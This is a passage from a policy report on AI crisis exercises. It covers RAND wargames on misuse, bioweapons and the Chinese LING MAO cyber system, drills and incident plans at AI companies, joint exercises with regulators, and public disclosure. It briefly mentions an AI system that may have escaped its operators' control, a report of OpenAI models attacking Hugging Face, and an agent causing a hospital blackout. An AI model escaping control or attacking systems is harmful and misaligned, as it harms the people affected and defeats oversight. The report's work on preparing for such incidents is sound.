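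In all three sessions, the government had backed the developer, so it is hard to tell how much that backing slowed participants. They might have hesitated almost as long over any company that employed thousands of people. Organisers could test this by running some sessions with a domestic developer that had never received public support. Comparing only with a foreign developer would leave it unclear whether politics or legal power explained any difference.

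The exercise also suggests that a company could gain influence without seeking it, because the government has already tied its own reputation to the success of FlowGPT's developer. By contrast, Shenk, Girven and colleagues report that players in their games feared that a few AI companies might resist oversight and capture political processes. Ministers could reduce the developer's influence by stating, when they announce the funding, what would make them suspend it. A later suspension would then look more like keeping a promise than admitting a mistake.

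Participants also wanted to use the attention, money and political will that the crisis brought to make lasting improvements in preparation. This may make it easier for ministers to change course, because they can present a new evaluation body as progress. However, a government that funds evaluators only in response to a crisis will have to handle that crisis without them.

### What the open-weight rival took away

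In the first turn, ministers have leverage because there is a company they can pressure. They can ask it to close criminals' accounts, strengthen the model's safeguards or restrict the model's riskiest functions to customers with verified identities. If the company refuses, they can threaten its funding.

None of this works on the rival open-weight model in the second turn. Criminals can download the model, run it on their own computers and remove any safeguards. They have no account for the developer to close, and they leave no records with the developer for a government to request. Even if the developer takes the files off its website, existing copies will still work.

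Ministers can still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they gain much less by doing so. Suppose restricting FlowGPT would prevent 80 attacks a week. If criminals can carry out nine in ten of those attacks with the open-weight model instead, the restriction prevents only eight, while honest users lose as much as before. It could do more harm than good if hospitals and banks rely on FlowGPT to find weaknesses in their own systems. Even if the cabinet acted against its national champion in the first turn, the benefit may last only until the open-weight model appears.

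The loss of leverage is especially severe in the script because the rival is as capable as FlowGPT. If a real open-weight model were six months behind, restricting the stronger model could still keep its best capabilities from many criminals for about that long. Organisers could run a version with a weaker rival to see whether ministers use the extra time to protect vulnerable systems.

Participants' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on important systems. Simulated attacks help find weaknesses whichever model the criminals use, so they are worth doing in both turns. But national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't tell what to protect first. Participants therefore prioritised systematic reviews of cyberdefences,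 which would be a no-regret action if agencies did them before an incident. Participants also found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. For example, a water company can act the same day on a message that names the software it needs to update.

Participants also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only within small groups of trusted allies or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. Broad sharing would protect more people, because criminals with a downloaded model can attack any country, but a hostile state could exploit a list of unrepaired weaknesses. One compromise would be to tell everyone how to recognise an attack but only close allies which systems are still vulnerable. Participants found international negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments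 could activate quickly. Governments could sensibly start by agreeing what to share with whom, because they can do this without knowing which model will be misused.

### What to restrict in Viral Uplift

Participants in RAND's virus scenario also had to choose between controlling a model and controlling the people who might misuse it. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues raise another issue, whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". Roughly, a force multiplier makes existing threats worse, while a game changer creates new kinds of threats.

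How many people AI helps to cause serious harm affects what a government should restrict. If AI mainly helps 50 groups that intelligence agencies already know about, the agencies may be able to watch them all, and everyone else can keep their access to AI. If it gives 50,000 unknown people the same ability, watching them is hopeless and restricting the models becomes more attractive. Two participants who disagree about restrictions may therefore differ only in how many dangerous people they expect. A facilitator could ask each of them for an estimate before the group debates the policy.

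Restrictions also require someone to control the model. If a dangerous model were open-weight, officials who favoured restrictions would have the same difficulty as the ministers in the second turn of the FlowGPT exercises. They could try to prevent the release of more capable models, but they couldn't recall one that was already out.

Participants also disagreed about how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Better evidence could help them estimate how much useful research a restriction would delay, but people who trusted the same estimate might still disagree about how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

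Participants gave the highest priority to enhanced biological surveillance and early warning systems, which would not restrict AI. The capabilities that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues list also include monitoring and analysis of proliferation, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning is useful whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, and it also helps with natural outbreaks, so people who disagree about AI can agree to pay for it.

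The scenario may have encouraged this preference, because participants face a pandemic and anyone in that position would wish they had known sooner. If the exercise began with an AI company reporting a suspicious customer, they might care more about intelligence or limits on the model. The ranking is good evidence of what people want once an outbreak has started, but weaker evidence of how a government should divide its budget beforehand.

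Another key issue was where to set thresholds for escalation and deterrence. In the FlowGPT exercises, a government uses a threshold to decide when to treat attacks as its own national emergency, and it can keep that threshold secret. In Viral Uplift, where states are racing to acquire similar weapons, a deterrence threshold is the point at which the United States would retaliate for another state's actions. It can deter that state only if the state knows about it, but if the threshold is public, rivals also learn how far they can go without retaliation.

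### Why Cyber Surprise participants favoured escalation

Deterrence may be harder still when the weapon is software. RAND explored such a crisis in its Cyber Surprise scenario, which it ran six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the president's Principals Committee. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, summarises RAND's report.

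In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse, write and repair software. As China starts using it, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks because the weaknesses it relied on are disappearing. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a major typhoon, which threatens its communications and semiconductor production. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its guilt. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI system may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be taking advantage of the confusion.

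As in Robot Insurgency, participants didn't know who the attacker was, but many argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model.

This seems reckless if the purpose is retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. But several participants described the situation as "use it or lose it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Someone who wants to prevent such a shift may favour sabotage even if China had nothing to do with the attacks. The decision then depends mainly on how powerful LING MAO is. Participants lacked reliable intelligence on its capabilities and on the progress of comparable American models, so they could hardly judge whether China was ahead.

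A calculation shows why people hurry when they are about to lose access. Suppose there is a 50% chance that LING MAO would give China a decisive advantage, and analysts will know for certain in a week. Sabotage has a 60% chance of success today, but a 20% chance next week. Stopping a decisive system is worth 10 units, and attacking a system that poses no such threat is worth −*L* units. Acting today has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × *L*, or 3 − 0.5*L*. If the committee waits and attacks only if the analysts confirm the danger, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, or 1. Acting today is therefore better if *L* is less than 4.

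If sabotage were still 60% likely to work next week, waiting would be worth 3, and acting today would be worse for any *L* above zero. So the argument for acting today depends entirely on the loss of access. Including the cost of Chinese retaliation would, if anything, strengthen the case for waiting.

Participants may have underestimated *L*, partly because there was no Chinese team to retaliate. Booth and Reddie (2026) suggest another reason in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*. Cyber operations are generally less destructive than nuclear and most conventional attacks, which can make them seem less risky to use and easier to absorb. A committee that would never bomb a Chinese data centre might agree to sabotage the software inside it, even though Beijing might see little difference between the two.

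Beijing might also point out that LING MAO had so far been repairing Chinese software, and that Washington would praise an American company for fixing its own products that quickly. Participants had some reason to be afraid, because a system that finds weaknesses in Chinese software can probably find them in American software too. But a facilitator could ask them to write down what they would think if China sabotaged an American system that did the same work, which should give them a better idea of how China might respond.

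Sabotage could also end the United States' remaining access to Chinese networks, its best source of the missing intelligence, which might help it find out what LING MAO can do. Booth and Reddie explain that cyber capabilities often lose their value once the other side learns about them and repairs the weakness they exploit. A committee that uses its access for sabotage may therefore have no way to check later whether the attack was necessary or whether it worked.

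Six runs of one script can't show that disappearing access caused the escalation. Participants who would have favoured sabotage anyway may have found "use it or lose it" a convenient argument. To find out, organisers could let half the groups keep their access and compare the results. Booth and Reddie use wargames as experiments to collect large sets of human decisions, and have built one called Tantalus to study deterrence in cyberspace. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND has begun playing to study when competitors in AI might attack a rival to slow it down, and how their willingness to take risks depends on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

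An opponent who responds to their moves might make participants more careful. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise with such an opponent on 21 July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The agent may be a good guide to China's past operations, but none of them involved a system like LING MAO. It could still make the players deal with some of the consequences of an attack.

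### Facts, authority and values

A group may hesitate because it lacks facts, because nobody has the authority to act, or because its members have different values. To find out which, a facilitator can ask whether everyone would agree if they had the missing facts. If so, the facilitator can ask who would carry out the decision. If not, the dispute is about values. The table groups the main difficulties in the three scenarios by cause, although some have more than one.

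| Scenario | Missing facts | Missing authority or power | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | How dangerous the model is, and which infrastructure is most exposed | Declaring a crisis without an agreed threshold, stopping the open-weight rival, acting quickly with other countries | How much political and economic loss to accept in order to restrain a national champion |
| Viral Uplift | Whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer | Controlling states and groups outside American jurisdiction | How much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security |
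| Cyber Surprise | Who is attacking, what LING MAO can do, how far American models have progressed | Protecting infrastructure and coordinating with allies without a playbook | How much risk of war to accept in order to prevent a Chinese lead |

Ministers debated whether FlowGPT had caused a crisis. Even an exact count of the attacks would not have settled the question, because nobody had agreed beforehand how many attacks would count as a crisis. The open-weight rival posed a different problem. Parliament could quickly ban the model and give ministers all the legal authority they wanted, but criminals could still run the copies they already had.

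Uncertainty contributed to delay in the FlowGPT exercises, but in Cyber Surprise many participants wanted to act before they knew more. The FlowGPT ministers faced certain political damage if they acted, while the harm from waiting was uncertain. In Cyber Surprise, the harm from waiting was visible because American access was disappearing. The participants and their roles also differed, so this comparison can't prove that the deadline made the difference. It does suggest that facilitators should watch for both waiting too long and acting too soon, and ask a hesitant group what it loses by waiting and an impatient one what it could learn in another day.

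Governments can prepare for each kind of difficulty. They can build the capacity to evaluate models and survey vulnerable infrastructure before an incident. Filling gaps in authority may take little more than a meeting and some signatures, at least within one country. Questions of values are harder to settle, but before ministers know which AI company will be involved, they can discuss how much damage would justify suspending its main product. They will probably answer more honestly before they have funded the company and praised it in public.

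## Exercises inside AI companies and with regulators

The ministers in the FlowGPT exercises relied on a developer to tell them what its model was doing and to restrict it. In a real incident, ministers would be better off if the developer's staff had rehearsed both tasks. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, once promised to hold exercises. OpenAI has since given its promise a lower priority, and Anthropic has dropped its promise from the governance commitments in its main safety policy.

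### OpenAI's safety drills

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI (2023) assigned a Preparedness team to manage "safety drills". A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would call for the drills, with at least one recommended each year. OpenAI wanted to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and work out the right "default" responses to foreseeable ones. Because the drills were also meant for working out responses, they would have been partly tabletop exercises.

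OpenAI also wanted to test its responses against the pressures of its business and its culture. RAND's exercises can't do this, because no participant loses money when the group recommends a shutdown. A company can create that pressure by inviting the head of sales and adding an inject in which the largest customer threatens to leave. If only safety staff take part, they may agree within minutes to withdraw a model without learning who would have objected.

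The drills were one of the framework's accountability measures, along with independent audits. But the Safety Advisory Group could only recommend a drill. The company's leadership made the decision, which the board could overrule, and OpenAI didn't promise to publish the results.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "deprioritize safety drills" as its tenth change. OpenAI explained that it was moving to a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (having people attack them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. One argument for this is that OpenAI now releases models more often, and a safeguard that worked during last year's drill may not work on this month's model.

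Red-teaming mostly tests the safeguards, while a drill tests the people who have to act when the safeguards fail. A red team may get past a filter in an hour, but that doesn't show how long executives would take to withdraw the model. Some of the measures OpenAI suggests do concern its response, such as how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). This is useful, but it only measures specialists doing a familiar job. It doesn't cover a case in which no fix exists and somebody has to decide whether to keep a dangerous product available or anger a customer by withdrawing it.

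Both versions of the framework have a fast track for risks that develop rapidly. The Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may act without the group. An exercise could check whether the designee knows about this role and can be reached at night or on a weekend.

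### A response plan without a promise to practise it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties. It outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Both versions of the Preparedness Framework contain less detail on incident response. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They then judge whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the harm and look for its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also determines whether it must report the incident, and holds a retrospective "if needed".

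The framework doesn't mention drills or exercises, but it describes the plan in enough detail to suggest what an exercise should test. For example, OpenAI plans to take the information for its external reports from the investigation and the repair work, but a deadline may arrive before anyone knows the cause. A facilitator could stop the discussion when the deadline passes and ask for the report as it stands. This could show, before a real incident, whether the company's lawyers would refuse to send a report that gives the cause as unknown.

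Another problem is deciding which incidents count. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The response plan is broader still. The corrupted records in the invented hospital example might kill nobody, or they might kill 60 people over several months without anyone linking the deaths to the records. An exercise based on this example would show whether staff start the response plan before they know how many people the tool has harmed.

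### The reported end of the Preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relied on that report, and TNW later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

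OpenAI doesn't dispute that it has divided responsibility by subject among senior staff, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether a team still exists. TNW also reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, now works on the implications of self-improving AI. The Frontier Governance Framework still lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it.

OpenAI gave drills a lower priority more than a year before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation can't be the reason. It could still affect who would organise an exercise now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He has a point, since specialists who work next to the engineers may notice a problem sooner and know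 whom to call. But some incidents, such as the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, involve more than one specialism. If the cybersecurity and self-improvement leads each rehearse only their own part, they won't practise handing the incident to each other. Jain, or someone working for her, would have to arrange a joint exercise for that.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a more specific commitment than OpenAI's. The company promised to write internal procedures for incident scenarios, including pausing training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks or other weaknesses in models already in use, possibly by restricting access in an emergency. The company also wrote, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness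 for incident scenarios", but did not say how often.

These three scenarios cover theft and misuse fairly well, but none involves a model that escapes its operators' control or harms people in ordinary use without anyone attacking it. Anthropic said only that its scenarios "include" these three, so it may have prepared for others.

The promise no longer appears among the governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. These commitments cover subjects such as reporting violations, briefing the trust that helps oversee the company, and reviewing compliance. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February, as a "comprehensive rewrite", so the promise may have been lost in the rewrite rather than removed because of a decision about exercises.

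Anthropic may well still hold exercises, but outsiders have lost a way to check. Both versions of the policy provide for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Under the earlier version, a reviewer could have asked for the dates of the exercises and the names of attendees. A reviewer has no reason to ask for these under the later version, which no longer includes the promise to hold exercises. Even the earlier review could only have confirmed that an exercise took place, because Anthropic limited it to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes".

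Anthropic could easily restore the promise. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades itself against the roadmap's goals. A goal such as "Hold two exercises this year, one of them on loss of control" would be easy to grade.

According to a Google DeepMind passage quoted in *All the labs AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), once a model reaches an "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability, corporate bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council will review and approve the response plan. This is flexible, but an exercise would quickly show whether staff know which council to call, and could also measure how long approval takes. If the councils meet only on set days, the company also needs a rule for warnings that arrive between meetings.

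| Policy | Procedure for emergencies | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Fast track to the Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Drills, at a recommended minimum of once a year |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Fast track kept | Lower priority than before |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Not mentioned |
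| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | Internal procedures for three named scenarios | Promised, with no frequency |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | None among the governance commitments | None among the governance commitments |
| Google DeepMind, passage on alert thresholds | Corporate councils approve a response plan | Not mentioned |

### What the companies are reported to do

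These policies contain promises and procedures but don't describe any exercise that took place. The best evidence of actual practice is an October 2026 Axios article, which the news site Ya Libnan republished. Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected the most likely catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

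An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". This closely matches the definition of a tabletop exercise, so OpenAI evidently still holds them in some form, despite giving drills lower priority in 2025. The spokesperson added that the company doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The statement doesn't include how often the exercises take place, who attends, or whether they have led to any changes. Anthropic declined to comment.

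The rest comes from people Axios doesn't name, who say the planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They don't think regulation can pass now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. Many insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

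OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm any of these details. Its wording is so general that it could describe rehearsing how to cut off a runaway agent or rehearsing a congressional hearing. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* doesn't provide independent support, because it retells the Axios article and repeats the same statement.

If Axios is right about the focus, the companies are mainly rehearsing what happens after the harm. Some of that is legitimate, because legislators will write laws in a hurry after a catastrophe and will write better ones if someone has already explained that nobody can recall an open-weight model. But the company under suspicion is a poor choice as their only source for such explanations. A group that spends the exercise on the politics of a blackout also doesn't practise restoring power. Backcasting would at least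 let the group ask what could have prevented the cyberattack.

The forecast of six to 12 months also deserves some caution, because Axios doesn't report how many insiders it asked or what they would count as a major event. Insiders may still know something that others don't, since they see unreleased models and unpublished incidents. But a company doesn't have to believe the forecast to prepare, because even a small chance of a major event within a year would justify an exercise that takes 20 people an afternoon.

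### What legal duties add

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of laws and codes including California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The response plan covers the critical safety incidents that companies must report under SB 53. In the EU, a serious incident may also lead the company to revise its Model Report, the document in which it justifies treating a model's risks as acceptable. Staff could therefore have to report what went wrong to one authority while reconsidering for another whether the model should have been on the market.

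OpenAI apparently doesn't think these rules require it to describe an exercise programme, since the document it wrote to comply with them doesn't describe one. A regulator might disagree. Still, the omission suggests that requiring companies to have a plan won't by itself lead them to tell the public whether they practise it.

Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents and reserves its scaling policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important. This is another reason not to conclude that it stopped holding exercises when it rewrote the policy.

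Including legal duties can make a company's exercise more realistic. The scenario writer should take the deadline, the definition of an incident and the name of the authority from the current legal texts, and have a lawyer check them, because these may differ between places. The company's structure also matters. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited, which has its own board, is responsible for compliance with the EU code. If an incident affects users in both places, engineers in California may have to brief directors in Dublin before either group understands what happened. An exercise that includes only the Californian staff would not test that briefing.

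### When one participant regulates another

A company can rehearse its call to a regulator with a colleague playing the regulator, but they will probably be too helpful. In a joint exercise, the people who would handle the call in a real incident play themselves. The company learns what the regulator will ask first, and the regulator learns how little the company may know on the first day.

Exercises with a regulator are difficult because the regulator may later have to punish the company. Companies in CISA's AI exercises could worry about what the agency would do with their information, but with a regulator they also have to worry about fines. Unless the organisers deal with this, the company will send its lawyers and share nothing useful.

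A company may stay quiet about a fault during an exercise if admitting it could lead to a fine. Suppose that openly discussing a known fault in its incident reporting procedure would lead to an improvement worth $4 million to the company, but there is a 20% chance that the regulator will use the admission to impose a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so the company keeps quiet. If an agreement lowers that chance to 5%, the expected fine falls to $2.5 million and the company gains by speaking. In reality, it would also worry about lawsuits and press coverage, which the regulator doesn't control.

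Full immunity would go too far, because a company could mention every violation it knew of during the exercise and then claim protection for all of them. A narrower agreement could bar the regulator from using anything said or written in the exercise as evidence, but let it act on evidence it obtains in other ways. Duties to report real incidents would still apply. If a participant realises during the exercise that something similar is happening at the company now, the facilitator should stop the exercise so the company can deal with it.

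The agreement also has to cover whether the regulator can follow up on leads from the exercise. An official who hears about a faulty procedure could order a routine inspection the next day and find the evidence independently. If the regulator wants to keep this right, it should say so at the start, even though companies will then be more guarded. It can reduce the problem by sending the staff who would answer the company's call in a crisis, not those who decide on fines. Participants should also ask beforehand who could obtain the notes later, such as a court or a journalist using a freedom of information law.

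Much of this worry disappears if the exercise is about a fictional company, as RAND Europe and its partners did with FlowGPT. Participants can criticise the fictional company's decisions without admitting anything about their own employer, but they don't test a real plan. Each company might therefore test its own plan in private first, then join the regulator for an exercise on a fictional incident. It would bring only what the two sides need from each other, such as telephone numbers, the contents of a first report, and the name of the person who can suspend a model.

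### Competitors in the same room

A regulator that invites several developers to the same exercise can rehearse incidents that affect them all. For example, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on the others', and the company that finds out first has to decide whether to warn its competitors. It may hesitate because the warning would reveal a weakness in its own product.

The companies can practise this without discussing prices, customers or release dates, which competition law gives them good reason to avoid. Each company can sit in its own room with its own handout and send messages through the facilitator, who then sees what each company told the others and when. That record is hard to reconstruct from an open conversation. At the end, the companies can compare the warnings they sent with the ones they would have liked to receive.

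Separate rooms would also help to test an argument that Anthropic makes in its current policy. If one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. An exercise could present evidence of a dangerous fault that probably affects every leading model. Each company would decide in secret whether to suspend its own model, and the facilitator would reveal all the decisions together. In the next turn, the regulator could offer to collect conditional promises, so that each company suspends its model only if the rest do. If more companies suspended under this arrangement, that would be evidence that they need a coordinator more than they need persuading, though weak evidence, because a fictional suspension does a company no harm and the regulator is watching.

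### Who writes the scenario

If the regulator writes the scenario, the companies may suspect a trap, and the technical details may be wrong. If a company writes it, the crisis will probably be one the company handles well. It seems best to have the scenario written by an outside organisation with experience of exercises, with advice from engineers and officials who won't play. The organisation should let both sides correct factual errors, such as a capability no model could have, but shouldn't let either side remove an event because it would be embarrassing.

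The writer could also ask each side privately for one inject. The regulator might want to see how the company responds when a hospital sends the regulator conflicting reports. The company might want to see how the regulator responds when two agencies demand the same records and give contradictory orders. Companies will be reluctant to criticise their regulator directly, so the facilitator should collect comments in writing and remove the names.

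Take the electricity company's AI agent that misreads a faulty sensor and cuts the power to a hospital, and suppose that 12 electricity companies use the same agent. In the first turn, the developer has logs in which the agent seems to have followed its instructions. The electricity company knows about the hospital but hasn't found the faulty sensor. The regulator has heard about the blackout from a journalist, and nobody has told it that an AI agent was involved.

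The developer has to decide whether to suspend the agent at the other 11 companies, which would then have to balance their networks by hand. It also has to decide when to call the regulator and what to tell it. The regulator has to decide what to do with a report that gives no cause. In the second turn, the electricity company finds the sensor, and a rival developer's team, in another room, learns that its own agent relies on the same type. The rival must choose between warning the regulator, warning its customers, and quietly fixing the problem.

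After the exercise, each organisation could get a private list of its own problems. The shared report would contain only the problems between organisations, each with a person responsible for fixing it and a deadline. A short public version could give the scenario, the types of organisation that took part and the number of problems still unresolved. Outsiders would learn more from this than from the policies in the table, without finding out which company hesitated.

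### Agreeing on actions in advance

In many of these exercises, participants lose time working out who has authority, which they could have settled beforehand. Committing in advance also protects decisions from the pressures that OpenAI wanted to test in its drills. An engineer needs less courage to stop a profitable product under a written rule than on her own judgment. In the Intelligence Rising games, no team ever delayed its most advanced system over imminent safety concerns, which is another reason for such rules.

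The electricity example shows how such a rule could work. Suppose that suspending the agent costs $200,000 an hour, and that leaving it running does $5 million of harm an hour if the fault affects all 12 companies. If suspension prevents all of this harm, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a fault affecting all 12 companies is above 4%. Engineers will seldom rule out a 4% chance in the first hour. The developer could therefore authorise its duty manager to suspend the agent for up to six hours without asking anyone. This would cost at most $1.2 million, and any extension would need a new decision by executives.

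The objection is that a fixed rule can fail in a case its writers didn't foresee. For example, one of the electricity companies may have dismissed the staff who knew how to balance the network by hand, so suspending the agent there would cause another blackout. The duty manager would then have to either do harm by following the rule or break it and explain why the company's safety commitments are optional.

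Anthropic's experience shows how easily this can happen even with a modest rule. An early version of its policy required it to test its models every three months. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests. It judged that this and a few similar lapses posed minimal risk, extended the interval to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Better tests were probably worth a three-day delay, but relaxing a rule after breaking it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the next rule will last.

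Anthropic changed its larger commitments for a different reason. In its 2025 policy, it promised to withdraw a model from use, or in the extreme case delete its weights, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. By 2026, it had decided that it could not commit to taking the most ambitious measures regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones take the lead, has not yet arisen. Sympathetic readers will think the company corrected a rule before it did damage, while sceptics will think it removed the rule before it became expensive to follow. Both interpretations support working through that competitive scenario in an exercise before publishing a commitment.

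A promise to delete a model's weights is also dangerous because deletion can't be undone. If the model has already harmed someone, investigators may need the weights to find out why. A rule requiring the company to lock the weights away, with access for investigators only, would be easier to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

Other commitments are vague on points that participants in an exercise would argue about. For models with the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to TNW, the company slowed work on its next model in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities. Whether a slowdown satisfies the commitment depends on which safeguards the company has specified and on what "development" includes. Executives will find it easier to settle this before a launch date depends on the answer,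 so they could use an exercise to decide whether staff may still test the model's safety or use it to write code during a halt.

Anthropic has committed that, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is an even harder judgment to make. An exercise could give groups of executives ambiguous intelligence about a rival and ask whether the lead still exists. Half the groups could learn beforehand that a delay would be expensive. If those groups tended to see the rival as closer, the company would know that someone without a stake in the launch should make this judgment.

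Commitments seem to work best as defaults that people can depart from openly. The rule names who acts, what they do and when it expires. Anyone who departs from it must record why at the time, and somebody outside the team reads the explanation within a day or two. In the electricity example, the duty manager could leave the agent running at the company that can't manage without it and suspend it at the others. An employee who only wanted to avoid an awkward call to a customer would have to give that reason in writing.

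Exercises can also show where a default rule fails. A company could write 20 one-page incidents, apply the rule to each, and ask people who didn't write the rule whether the result was sensible. Even if the rule passed all 20, it could fail in up to about 14% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit doesn't apply to incidents unlike any of the 20. The company should therefore ask its customers and critics to write some of the incidents, because they will think of hospitals and power networks that its own staff have never seen.

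## Rehearsing what to tell the public

A duty manager who can suspend an AI agent without approval still has to leave the public explanation to others, usually executives, lawyers and press officers. They may need longer to agree on a three-sentence statement than the engineers needed to act. In the invented hospital exercise, a journalist calls at 10:30, and whatever the managers tell her, even "no comment", is their first public statement. They must decide half an hour later whether to keep using the AI tool that is corrupting patients' records.

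### Choices behind a first statement

People in danger need to hear early, but the first account of an incident is often wrong. If the managers wait for certainty, patients may take a wrong dose, and somebody else may announce the problem first. If they speak at once, they may have to retract part of their statement, and the correction may not reach everyone who heard the original. The choice is easier when the group separates instructions from explanations. "Check the label on your medicine" is good advice whether the cause is a faulty update or an attack, so the managers can give it immediately and explain the cause later.

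A warning can also help attackers. Suppose 1,000 organisations use software with a weakness that attackers have begun to exploit, and a repair is ten days away. Attackers break into five organisations a day, so without a warning there would be 50 break-ins. A warning lets 600 organisations disconnect the software immediately. If the other 400 are no more likely to be attacked than before, they suffer two break-ins a day, or 20 in all. But the warning may alert more attackers to the weakness, and if it makes each exposed organisation more than 2.5 times as likely to be attacked, it causes more break-ins than it prevents.

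A private message to the organisations at risk should keep that multiple low. Shamir and colleagues report that participants in the FlowGPT exercises also preferred specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations. Withholding a warning protects people less when attackers find weaknesses quickly on their own. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between a vulnerability's detection and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. It isn't clear which vulnerabilities he meant. Even if the true figure were three days, silence would not protect anyone for the full ten days until the repair.

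Lawyers may object to any sentence that a court could read as an admission of fault. This is reasonable while the cause is unknown, because a company that blames itself or its supplier in the first hour may be wrong. But "our tool entered wrong doses" describes an event, and a company can say it without conceding negligence. A company could test this distinction under time pressure with an inject in which the legal department deletes that sentence ten minutes before publication. Participants then have to decide whether to overrule the lawyers, and they find out whether anyone has the authority to do so.

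The last choice is whether to issue a joint statement. This spares the public from comparing several versions, but the statement can't be released until every organisation has approved it. The developer, the hospitals and the regulator could instead agree on the facts and the time of release, then each publish their own statement. If they disagree about a fact, it seems better to say so than to hold back everything else.

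### What experiments on disclosure suggest

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic on mock jurors and found that the fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) applied the idea to organisations. In its experiment, people found an organisation more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when another party did. Those who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

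If early disclosure makes a crisis seem less severe than it is, people may take fewer precautions. The company should therefore state explicitly how large the danger is, and not rely on readers to infer it from the statement's tone.

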